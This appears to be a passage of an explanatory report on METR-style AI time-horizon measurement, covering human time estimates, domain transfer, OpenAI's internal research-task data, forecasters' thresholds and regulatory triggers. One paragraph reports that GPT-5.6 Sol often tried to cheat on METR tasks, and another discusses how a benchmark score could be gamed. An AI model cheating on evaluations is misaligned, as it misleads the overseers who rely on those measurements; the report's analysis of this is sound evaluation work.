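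Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, found a similar gap when people estimated time already spent. They had 381 people listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, then estimate how long each had taken and how long the whole session had lasted. The estimates for the parts added up to more than the actual time, while the estimates for the whole were too short by a roughly similar proportion. The first estimate also tended to pull later ones in the same direction. This offers another explanation for the effect of unpacking, which is that people overestimate a short part and the high figure then raises their estimate of the whole.

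Listing a task's parts (unpacking) or adding up separate estimates for them mostly pushes an estimate upwards. Roy and colleagues report that Forsyth and Burt found that adding separate estimates reduced the error on tasks people tended to underestimate, but produced overestimates on tasks they would otherwise have judged about right. According to Wiese and colleagues, unpacking helps less when a task has few parts, when the listed parts are easy, or when the task is far in the future. In some experiments, a detailed plan made people more optimistic. Carney (2023) reports that unpacking lengthens estimates only when the uncertainty is a matter of chance. If that holds up, unpacking would do little for a task whose length is uncertain because the estimator lacks knowledge.

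Dividing a task into subtasks doesn't seem to make people more realistic about their uncertainty. Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, asked advanced programming students for ranges as well as single times. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails of the students' estimates, and breaking the projects into subtasks made no difference.

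### Checking a structural estimate

A reader can test a structural estimate without redoing it:

- Imagine giving the task to ten strangers. If they would finish in about a tenth of the time, the total measures the quantity of work and says little about the length of a task.
- Find out whether the times for the parts are averages, medians or most likely values. Only averages can be added.
- Ask what happens when a step fails, and when anyone would notice.
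- Find out where the list of parts came from. A log of someone doing the work includes dead ends, which a plan or a finished product usually leaves out.
- Ask whether the times are for someone who has done these steps before.
- If the estimate is for a team's finishing time, count the points where several branches have to be complete.
- Use the same method on a similar task that somebody has timed. If the method gives 20 hours for a job that took 50, it needs correcting before anyone uses it on a longer one.

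Several moderate errors can add up to a large one. Suppose a plan has twenty steps with a median of 2 hours each, or 40 hours in total. If the times are log-normal with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the natural-log scale, the expected total is 55 hours. If one attempt in ten fails and has to be repeated, the total rises to 61 hours, and if such plans usually omit a fifth of the work, it rises to 77. But the corrections can overlap. If the 2-hour medians and their spread came from logs that already included repeated attempts, correcting for failures would count them twice, and the right total would be 69 hours.

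## When human time does not track difficulty for AI

Even a perfectly accurate estimate of how long a task takes people helps in judging an AI system only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is broadly true of METR's software tasks but less true of some other work, and in a few cases human time gives almost no information about difficulty for AI.

### Other domains

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. It first checked whether longer tasks were harder by measuring how much the odds of failure rise when task length doubles. On METR's own tasks, the odds rise about 1.8-fold. If they rose less than 1.28-fold for more than half the AI systems on a benchmark, METR considered a time horizon meaningless for that benchmark and left it out of its main results.

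| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

These horizons are long out of date, but the differences between domains are still useful. The link between length and difficulty was strongest on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. METR suspects that the hard problems there are also harder in ways unrelated to length.

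The short horizons for computer use probably had little to do with task length. In the OSWorld paper, 75% of the failures examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. People click accurately without thinking about it, so clicking adds almost nothing to the human time. METR also had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume that difficulty rose with task length as much as it did in its own suite.

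On the video benchmarks, video length had little effect on accuracy. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, the model would drop below 50% only on videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. To check whether the long videos contained a lot of irrelevant footage, METR ran another model, GPT-4o-mini, on 3,000 questions labelled with the length of the relevant segments. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero.

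METR's explanation is that answering questions about a longer video doesn't require more steps. Someone debugging a program for eight hours has many more chances to go wrong than someone who does it for one, whereas a question about a long film may depend on only two or three moments. However, a video's length doesn't measure how long a person needs to answer a question about it. Someone who can skip through an hour-long video may need only a few minutes, and METR had no data on how long people took. The result is therefore better evidence against using convenient substitutes for human time than against using human time itself. Price is another poor substitute. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with what the jobs paid.

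The link between human time and difficulty for AI can also weaken as AI improves. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, human time seemed to predict the results of the older GPT-4 Turbo well but those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly. The best systems did almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones, which made the systems' time horizons impossible to measure reliably.

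Benchmarks cover a small part of the economy. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that these benchmarks don't test. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that used thousands of workers' evaluations and found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

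### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Even on METR's own tasks, difficulty for AI doesn't rise as steadily with human time as METR's standard curve assumes. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

They used item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. An examiner can tell that a question is hard because even strong students get it wrong, without knowing how long it takes. In the same way, the method estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each AI system from the pattern of successes and failures. With suitable units, the basic formula is:

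odds of success = e^(ability − difficulty)

A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of completing it. Nguyen and Fithian then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of shorter curves joined end to end, which can be steep in some places and nearly level in others. They used the same curve for all 26 systems and did not let expected difficulty fall as human time increased. The model also let individual tasks and families of similar tasks be harder or easier than their human time suggests.

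The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task was therefore only slightly harder for AI than a typical 3-minute one.

To illustrate the effect on time horizons, suppose that 3-minute tasks have a difficulty of 2.0, 30-minute tasks 2.4 and five-hour tasks 4.4.

| System's ability | 50% horizon | Success on 3-minute tasks | On 30-minute tasks | On five-hour tasks |
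|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3 minutes | 50% | 40% | 8% |
| 2.4 | 30 minutes | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| 4.4 | 5 hours | 92% | 88% | 50% |

The horizon grows tenfold between the first and second systems and tenfold again between the second and third. But the second system is barely better than the first at anything, while the third is far better than both.

Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch. It may come from the time METR's baseliners spent reading instructions and working out how to submit answers, which would make some easy tasks look long.

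To check their method, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some of the task families and predicted the results on the others. It was more accurate than a version of METR's curve on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems. METR's published horizons also matched the new estimates of ability almost perfectly once the two were on the same scale. So METR's chart is a good guide to which systems are more capable and by how much, even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

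This matters for future thresholds because the longest of the 228 tasks took 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might level off again, or rise more steeply, on longer tasks. If it levelled off between a week and a month of work, a slightly better system could jump from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon.

They also found that in 83% of cases, an AI system's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent, METR's type of curve would predict only about 60%. A system often either can do a particular task or can't, for reasons that the task's length doesn't capture.

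A task's subject matter can make it harder for an AI than the human time estimate implies. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on LessWrong, discusses why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task that takes humans two to four hours. That range had only six samples, most of them from security contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model on hacking because the skill can be misused. If so, the failures showed a gap in the model's training rather than a limit on the length of work it could do, and a developer could have raised its score by training on security contests. METR has since added many more long tasks, which makes this kind of distortion less likely.

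### Work that a computer can't score

METR scores nearly all of its tasks automatically, and Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems did worse on the messier ones than on others of the same length. Real work also has to satisfy people, and Lee points out that they may disagree about whether a finished job was done well.

In holistic scoring, someone judges the work as a whole, including whether other people could use and maintain it. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026), a summary of METR's work, reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Their reasons included poor code quality and failure to follow a project's conventions.

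Maintainers' rejections of code that passes the tests can greatly shorten a system's time horizon. Suppose a system passes the tests on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of 30-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks. If maintainers reject a quarter of the passing work at every length, its work is acceptable on only 50% of 30-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon falls from an hour to 30 minutes. If they reject half, the system would have to pass every test to reach 50%, so it has no 50% horizon. The human times would also have to increase, because people take longer to write code that maintainers accept than code that only passes the tests.

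METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

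Meanwhile, the best models did very well on the automatically scored tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A regulator who saw only that figure might expect such a model to competently handle test design work that takes a person a few days.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more demanding trial, in which researchers gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' human authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data, and they never fundamentally changed their approach after the first day. They also stopped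 with hours left and more than half of one budget unspent, so more time would probably not have helped. However, the trial covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach.

### OpenAI's research tasks

The best public evidence on everyday work comes from inside OpenAI. By October 2026, its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks rated as taking a human two to four hours and 35% of those rated at four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March.

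The hours are estimates, not timings of people doing the work. OpenAI said in September that it sorts the jobs researchers give its agents by how long a human would take, as a stand-in for difficulty. An AI classifier then judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out jobs whose outcome was uncertain. It didn't say who or what estimated the hours, or whether they refer to one of its own researchers or to a newcomer. It updated the method for the November figures.

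Success depended heavily on the type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two reported by iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
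| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October. They range from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure, with analysis at 58%.

The type of task seems to matter more than its length. In October, the odds of success fell by a factor of about 1.6 between two-to-four-hour tasks and four-to-eight-hour tasks, roughly a doubling of length. They fell by a factor of 11 between monitoring a training run and writing code for running models, as much as they would over about five doublings of length. Part of that difference may be due to length, because OpenAI's breakdown by type doesn't hold the hours constant and monitoring jobs may be shorter. But a single time horizon for "AI research" would clearly hide large differences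 between types of task.

The improvement since March may also be partly due to a change in the mix of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. If they began delegating harder tasks, the agents improved by more than the figures show.

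### Naam's argument

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that this kind of data contradicts the benchmark trend. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take humans about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 80% horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks predicted.

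Naam accepts that the benchmarks may accurately measure how AI performs on their own tasks. The dispute is over whether they show how AI performs at real work, especially at improving AI.

The benchmark figure in this comparison is partly an extrapolation. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons using the rule of thumb that every five-point increase doubles the 80% horizon. This implies a benchmark horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, but that figure isn't a METR measurement of the agents OpenAI's researchers were using.

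The gap also depends on the success rate chosen. A curve through OpenAI's two published rates for each month, using the geometric mean of each range of hours, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's partly by luck, because this curve includes no adjustment for impossible requests. At 50% success, the horizon is about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour working week, so the gap is nearly half as large as at 80%. The 50% horizon also doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew.

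The two horizons diverge because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve and kept the 80% horizon lower. Two groups of tasks are not much data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures are well below the shortest task in either group. OpenAI has also charted other task lengths, and a curve fitted to all of them could look different. Still, Naam's case for slow progress is much weaker at 50% than at 80%.

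Impossible requests can greatly lower the measured 80% horizon. If 10% of the jobs in OpenAI's October data were impossible, the agents' 80% horizon on the remaining jobs would be about 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, it would be about 44 minutes. METR checks its tasks to remove such faults, whereas a busy researcher may type a vague request and refine it after seeing the result.

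The two sets of hours may also refer to different people. METR's hours are for low-context workers, who took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same repairs. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the company's code, then 16 of their minutes correspond to between 80 minutes and five hours on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap shrinks to between 2- and 7-fold. Naam acknowledges that experts and generalists can differ in speed by up to tenfold and correctly argues that the total gap is much larger, but a tenfold correction would reduce it to about threefold. If OpenAI's estimates are already for a newcomer, the whole gap remains.

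METR and OpenAI also define success differently. METR counts a run as successful if it reaches the target score, while OpenAI's classifier judges whether the agent did what the researcher wanted. The second standard seems stricter, since maintainers sometimes reject code that passes its tests. OpenAI's two reports may not be comparable with each other. In September, OpenAI noted that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but it describes the November figures as the rate at which agents succeed on their own.

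Changing the definition of success can move a horizon by almost as much as Naam's gap, even when the tasks stay the same. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had often tried to cheat. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

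So Naam's data don't refute the benchmark trend, but they do show that a benchmark horizon of a week doesn't mean agents can be trusted with a week of ordinary research. OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's, which are easier to check. It also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be true even though agents fail most of the four-to-eight-hour jobs that researchers give them, because the claim covers only well-defined tasks.

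A system with a short time horizon on real work can still be important. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that is reliable only on 16-minute jobs can be more useful than a human assistant with the same limit, because the agent is fast and a researcher can run several at once. The survey is small and the choice was hypothetical, but it is more directly relevant than any time horizon to OpenAI's "High" threshold, which also uses a mid-career engineer as its reference point.

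### Inferring one domain from another

A regulator can't apply a time horizon measured in one domain to another. In early 2025, the same generation of models had horizons of more than an hour in programming but only a minute or two in operating a computer. A hospital regulator couldn't use a model's 40-hour horizon in software as a basis for expecting it to manage even one hour of a nurse's work.

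Growth rates transfer somewhat better across domains. METR found no domain in which horizons had stopped growing or were clearly slowing down, and computer use was improving about as fast as programming despite being about two years behind. A two-year lag is consistent with a 50-fold gap if horizons double every four months, but closing the same gap would take more than nine years at the 20-month doubling time seen in self-driving. METR cautions that its sample may favour domains where AI was about to improve, because people build benchmarks for skills that seem within reach.

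A long horizon in software is a good reason to test a model in a neighbouring field such as computer security, because both involve writing and understanding programs. But a short horizon in one field is poor evidence that a model is harmless in another. A regulator who relied on the computer-use results of early 2025 would have badly underestimated the same models' programming ability.

Before setting a threshold in hours for a new domain, a regulator could time people on a few dozen tasks of different lengths and run several AI systems on the same tasks. If the systems fail more often as the human time rises, a time horizon is a meaningful measure in that domain. Otherwise, METR suggests reporting the percentage of tasks that a system completes, or measuring how much faster people work with the system's help.

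## Choosing the number of hours, and what an error does to the threshold

Even where longer tasks are reliably harder for AI, measurements don't determine how many hours should count as a milestone, so someone has to choose. Forecasters have done this more often than regulators. The best-documented attempt is the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

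### The superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

One of the forecasters' two methods extends METR's trend until it reaches a required time horizon at 80% success. Each forecaster judged separately how long that horizon had to be.

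Lifland thought a system would probably be able to automate large coding projects if it could fairly consistently do real work that takes the best engineers six months. Anything under a week seemed very unlikely to be enough. Lifland then converted the six months to METR's scale. METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real projects do, and its baseliners are neither the best engineers nor familiar with the code, so an hour on that scale represents less real work. The conversion raised the requirement twentyfold, to ten years.

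Jurkovic, who worked at METR, chose a month and a half and treated ten years as a sensible upper bound. METR's baseliners had a 50% time horizon of about 90 minutes, so an AI system might do better than people at many coding tasks long before it could complete a year-long one.

To turn these judgments into distributions, each forecaster gave a range with an 80% chance of containing the right answer. Lifland's ran from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's from 16 hours to 4,000. The model treats the answer as log-normal, so its median is the geometric mean of the two ends:

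√(1/12 × 1,200) = 10 years

√(16 × 4,000) ≈ 253 hours, or about 1.5 months

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that Lifland doubted whether METR's tasks were a good proxy for real life, and thought a system might need a 1,200-year horizon on METR's scale to manage a few months of real work. Naam later calculated 33- and 41-fold gaps between benchmarks and real research. These figures are uncertain, but they make a twentyfold conversion look reasonable.

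The forecast started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and used a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would speed up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. This table shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Date if each takes 10% less than the last |
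|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | November 2033 | August 2028 |

The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic moves the milestone by 28 months if the doubling time stays constant, but by only eight if each doubling is shorter than the last. However many of these shrinking doublings there are, they take no more than 45 months in total. The horizon would therefore become infinite in December 2028, and the milestone could not come later than that, whatever number of hours is chosen.

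The full simulation also accounted for AI speeding up research, the time needed to make the system fast and cheap, and companies having better models than they release. Both forecasters' medians were in 2027. That agreement is poor evidence for either forecaster's required number of hours, because the two numbers differed by a factor of about 80.

### How the number changed

A month later, Lifland moved this model's median forecast from August 2027 to February 2029 without changing the required horizon. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, added 13 months.

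The group later switched to a different milestone, the "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now expected the time horizon to double faster. Kokotajlo had also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

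Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months. So perhaps a third of the shift in Kokotajlo's date came from a new opinion about what the hours meant. A forecaster can change a number like this whenever the evidence seems to call for it, but a regulator would have a harder time defending a legal threshold tightened because a new model was impressive.

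By August the group was no longer sure which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

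With uplift, the final number matters less. In the group's full model, an automated coder has an uplift of 32, and using that figure would delay the date by less than four months. But people disagree more about the starting point. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The simple calculation gives a wait of 33 months from a starting uplift of 1.2 and 13 months from 4.

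The group published another forecast in November, within days of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. This is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, because the company would have to prefer its AI researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers. The biggest influence on the new date was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. None of the simple extrapolations in the update uses a required number of hours.

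### A day, a week, a month or a year

No number of hours is a natural choice for the human level. The AI Futures Project points out that a good programmer can write both short and long programs, while a bad one can write neither. People handle long projects by dividing them into stages and learning what they need on the way, so no project length is clearly beyond them. The group considered using a human lifespan or infinity and found neither very principled.

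In practice people use round units of working time. The last column of the table shows how long the best systems would take to get from one unit to the next at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Mark | Working hours | Main support for it | Time from the previous mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8 | Evaluators can still afford to time people | – |
| Week | 40 | Lifland's judgment that less would almost certainly not be enough to automate coding | 8.4 months |
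| Month | 167 | New employees start to be useful after about a month | 7.4 months |
| Year | 2,000 | Kokotajlo's judgment after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.9 months |

A threshold of one day has the best supporting measurements, but even these are few. In its January suite, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer.

METR's second reason for choosing a month was an earlier definition of "one-month" artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do the same task. Such a system could write large applications and make scientific discoveries. However, a system with a 50% horizon of one month fails half of METR's month-long tasks, so it may not meet that definition. METR's first reason, the comparison with new employees, is closer to what METR measures, but it assumes that a system able to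 finish a self-contained month-long task could also learn how a company works.

Whichever unit a rule uses, it has to specify working time. METR's month is 167 hours because people cannot work around the clock, and Lifland and Jurkovic use 160, which makes almost no difference. A calendar month has 730 hours, so a developer who read "one month" that way would reach the threshold nearly eight months later.

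### Half the time, or four times out of five

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success rate. After METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, some commentators worried that the model was too good for METR's tasks to measure. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* replied that this was true only at an "arbitrary" 50%. He argued that the tasks still had plenty of room to test the model at 80% or 95%, and that reliability is the main weakness of this kind of AI.

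Under a threshold of eight hours, the choice of success rate would have decided whether that model was over the limit. Marcus gives its 50% horizon as about 16 hours, while a chart that Naam reproduces shows an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

Marcus is right that nobody should hand over a job to a system because it succeeds half the time, but a regulator worried about misuse also has to consider that someone who can recognise a success can try again. If attempts were independent, five attempts at 50% would give a 97% chance of at least one success. Retrying helps less in practice, since Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's repeated attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail. Still, a model that can do half of the dangerous tasks of a given length is already a concern, and a threshold based on a 95% success rate would not cover it.

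Lifland and Jurkovic chose an 80% success rate partly for practical reasons. METR sets task lengths from successful human attempts only, so a system exactly as skilled as the people, and as consistent across tasks, should score somewhat below 50%. AI systems are much less consistent across tasks than people, which by itself might justify requiring more than 90%. The forecasters expected a superhuman coder to be more consistent than current systems, so they settled on 80%, a rate for which METR already publishes horizons.

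An 80% horizon depends more on how the evaluator draws the curve than a 50% horizon does. According to METR's March 2026 note, reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

"80%" can also mean either the chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length or the average over all tasks of that length, including the unusually hard ones. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that horizons under the two meanings differ by about a factor of ten. The difference largely disappears at 50%, because unusually easy tasks roughly balance the unusually hard ones. A rule that uses 80% therefore has to specify which meaning applies.

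Measuring a 99% horizon would require many nearly faultless tasks. It would also require very short tasks, which METR considers harder to design and to time people on. METR therefore publishes no 99% figure, but it expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. Marcus answers that nobody has the data to show this. The 50% and 80% horizons fitted to OpenAI's internal figures grew at very different rates, which supports some caution.

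### Comparing AI with people at each length

Another proposal avoids picking a success rate. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an evaluator can plot success rate against task length for both people and the AI system and find where the curves cross. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a system's horizon as the longest task length at which it is more reliable than METR's baseliners. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, which suggested that AI would reach the human level in about 2026 or 2027.

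This comes closer to what a legislator probably means by "as capable as a professional", but a small change in slope can move the crossing point enormously. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.5, and an AI system has a horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 0.6. The curves cross at about 2,060 hours, or roughly a working year. If the system's slope were 0.55, they would cross at about 850,000 hours, more than 400 working years. If the slopes were equal, the curves would never cross.

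*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a similar result with real data. Its title gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which is about 840,000 calendar years. Assuming that people are about twice as good as the data imply reduced the estimate to 35.9 minutes. This assumption is plausible because METR's pay scheme encouraged baseliners to give up on hard tasks.

A regulator could instead fix the task length, at eight hours for example, and test whether the system succeeds as often as professionals who have good reason to finish. This would require better data on human failures than METR has, but it would avoid extrapolating two nearly parallel curves to the distant point where they cross.

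### The November reanalysis

METR's standard calculation treats each task's human time as exact. On 29 November 2026 ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the doubling time. The uncertainty comes from failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and tasks that no baseliner finished.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
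|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals on horizons widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Make all human times wrong by the typical spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

Random errors have little effect because they partly cancel over many tasks, but a systematic error doesn't cancel. If METR's baseliners as a group took 2.3 times as long as the right reference person, a gap as large as that between one ordinary professional and another, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long, though the doubling time would hardly change.

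Some corrections also point in opposite directions. If METR's suggested 30% cut to the best models' horizons and the increase for failed attempts both apply in full, the corrected horizon is between 10% below and 3% above the published figure. This range is unreliable because METR's estimate was very uncertain and the two corrections may overlap.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which is the one bias that might change the doubling time substantially. The reanalysis also kept METR's tasks unchanged. Changing the tasks can affect the doubling time more than correcting the times does, as it did in January, when METR enlarged its suite and the doubling time fell by about a fifth.

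### From an error in hours to an error in months

An error in the hours changes the date at which a trend crosses a threshold by a simple formula:

shift in date = doubling time × log₂(error factor)

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. This moves the date when models cross the threshold by about 4.3 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by about 8.4 months if it is 7 months.

| Error in the horizon | Doublings | Shift at 3.6 months | Shift at 7 months |
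|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.36 | 1.3 months | 2.5 months |
| 47% | 0.56 | 2.0 months | 3.9 months |
| Factor of 2.3 | 1.20 | 4.3 months | 8.4 months |
| Factor of 5 | 2.32 | 8.4 months | 16.3 months |
| Factor of 18 | 4.17 | 15.0 months | 29.2 months |

The factors of 5 and 18 are the smallest and largest gaps between the times of METR's contractors and those of the people who maintained the code. If a law doesn't specify which group's times it uses, the date at which its threshold is reached could therefore be ambiguous by more than a year, even at the present pace. The factor of 2.3 can be an error in either direction, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months the date could fall anywhere in a period of almost nine months.

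This shift is the same size whether the threshold is one doubling away or ten, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the number of doublings. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so a one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings away and a one-year horizon is 7.4. If the doubling time is off by 10%, the projected date moves by 1.4 months for the one-month horizon and 2.7 months for the one-year horizon.

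The shape of the trend can matter more than either error. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to METR's data and finds that they describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. To predict when AI will reach a threshold as distant as a working year, a forecaster has to choose between the curves mostly on grounds other than fit to past data.

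### A 16-hour trigger and Claude Opus 4.6

An error of a factor of 2.3 puts a forecast off by a few months, but it may lead a regulator to the wrong answer about whether a particular model meets a threshold. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and Lee gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. Suppose a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more. Each row below changes one thing.

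| How one reads the evidence | Horizon | Over 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 12 hours | No |
| Lower end of the interval | 5 hours | No |
| Upper end of the interval | 66 hours | Yes |
| Count failed human attempts | 15 to 18 hours | Borderline |
| Use the least favourable alternative curve | 8 hours | No |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7 hours | No |
| Human times were 2.3 times too long | 5 hours | No |
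| Human times were 2.3 times too short | 28 hours | Yes |

If the median is 12 hours and the upper half of the distribution is log-normal, there was about a 37% chance that the true horizon exceeded 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the lower end of the interval corresponds to a model six months short of the threshold, and the upper end to a model seven months past it.

A rule can compare the threshold with the central estimate or with either end of the interval. The next table gives the chance that each version of the rule would apply to a model, assuming that estimates have no systematic error and that intervals run from half to twice the estimate, as METR's usually do.

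| True horizon | Rule uses the upper end | Rule uses the central estimate | Rule uses the lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 2.5% | Almost 0% |
| 12 hours | 87% | 21% | Under 1% |
| 16 hours | 97.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 24 hours | Over 99% | 87% | 21% |
| 32 hours | Over 99% | 97.5% | 50% |

Using the upper end almost never misses models over the threshold, but it produces false alarms for most models at 12 hours. Using the lower end avoids false alarms but misses about four in five models at 24 hours. Using the central estimate produces both errors about equally often near the threshold.

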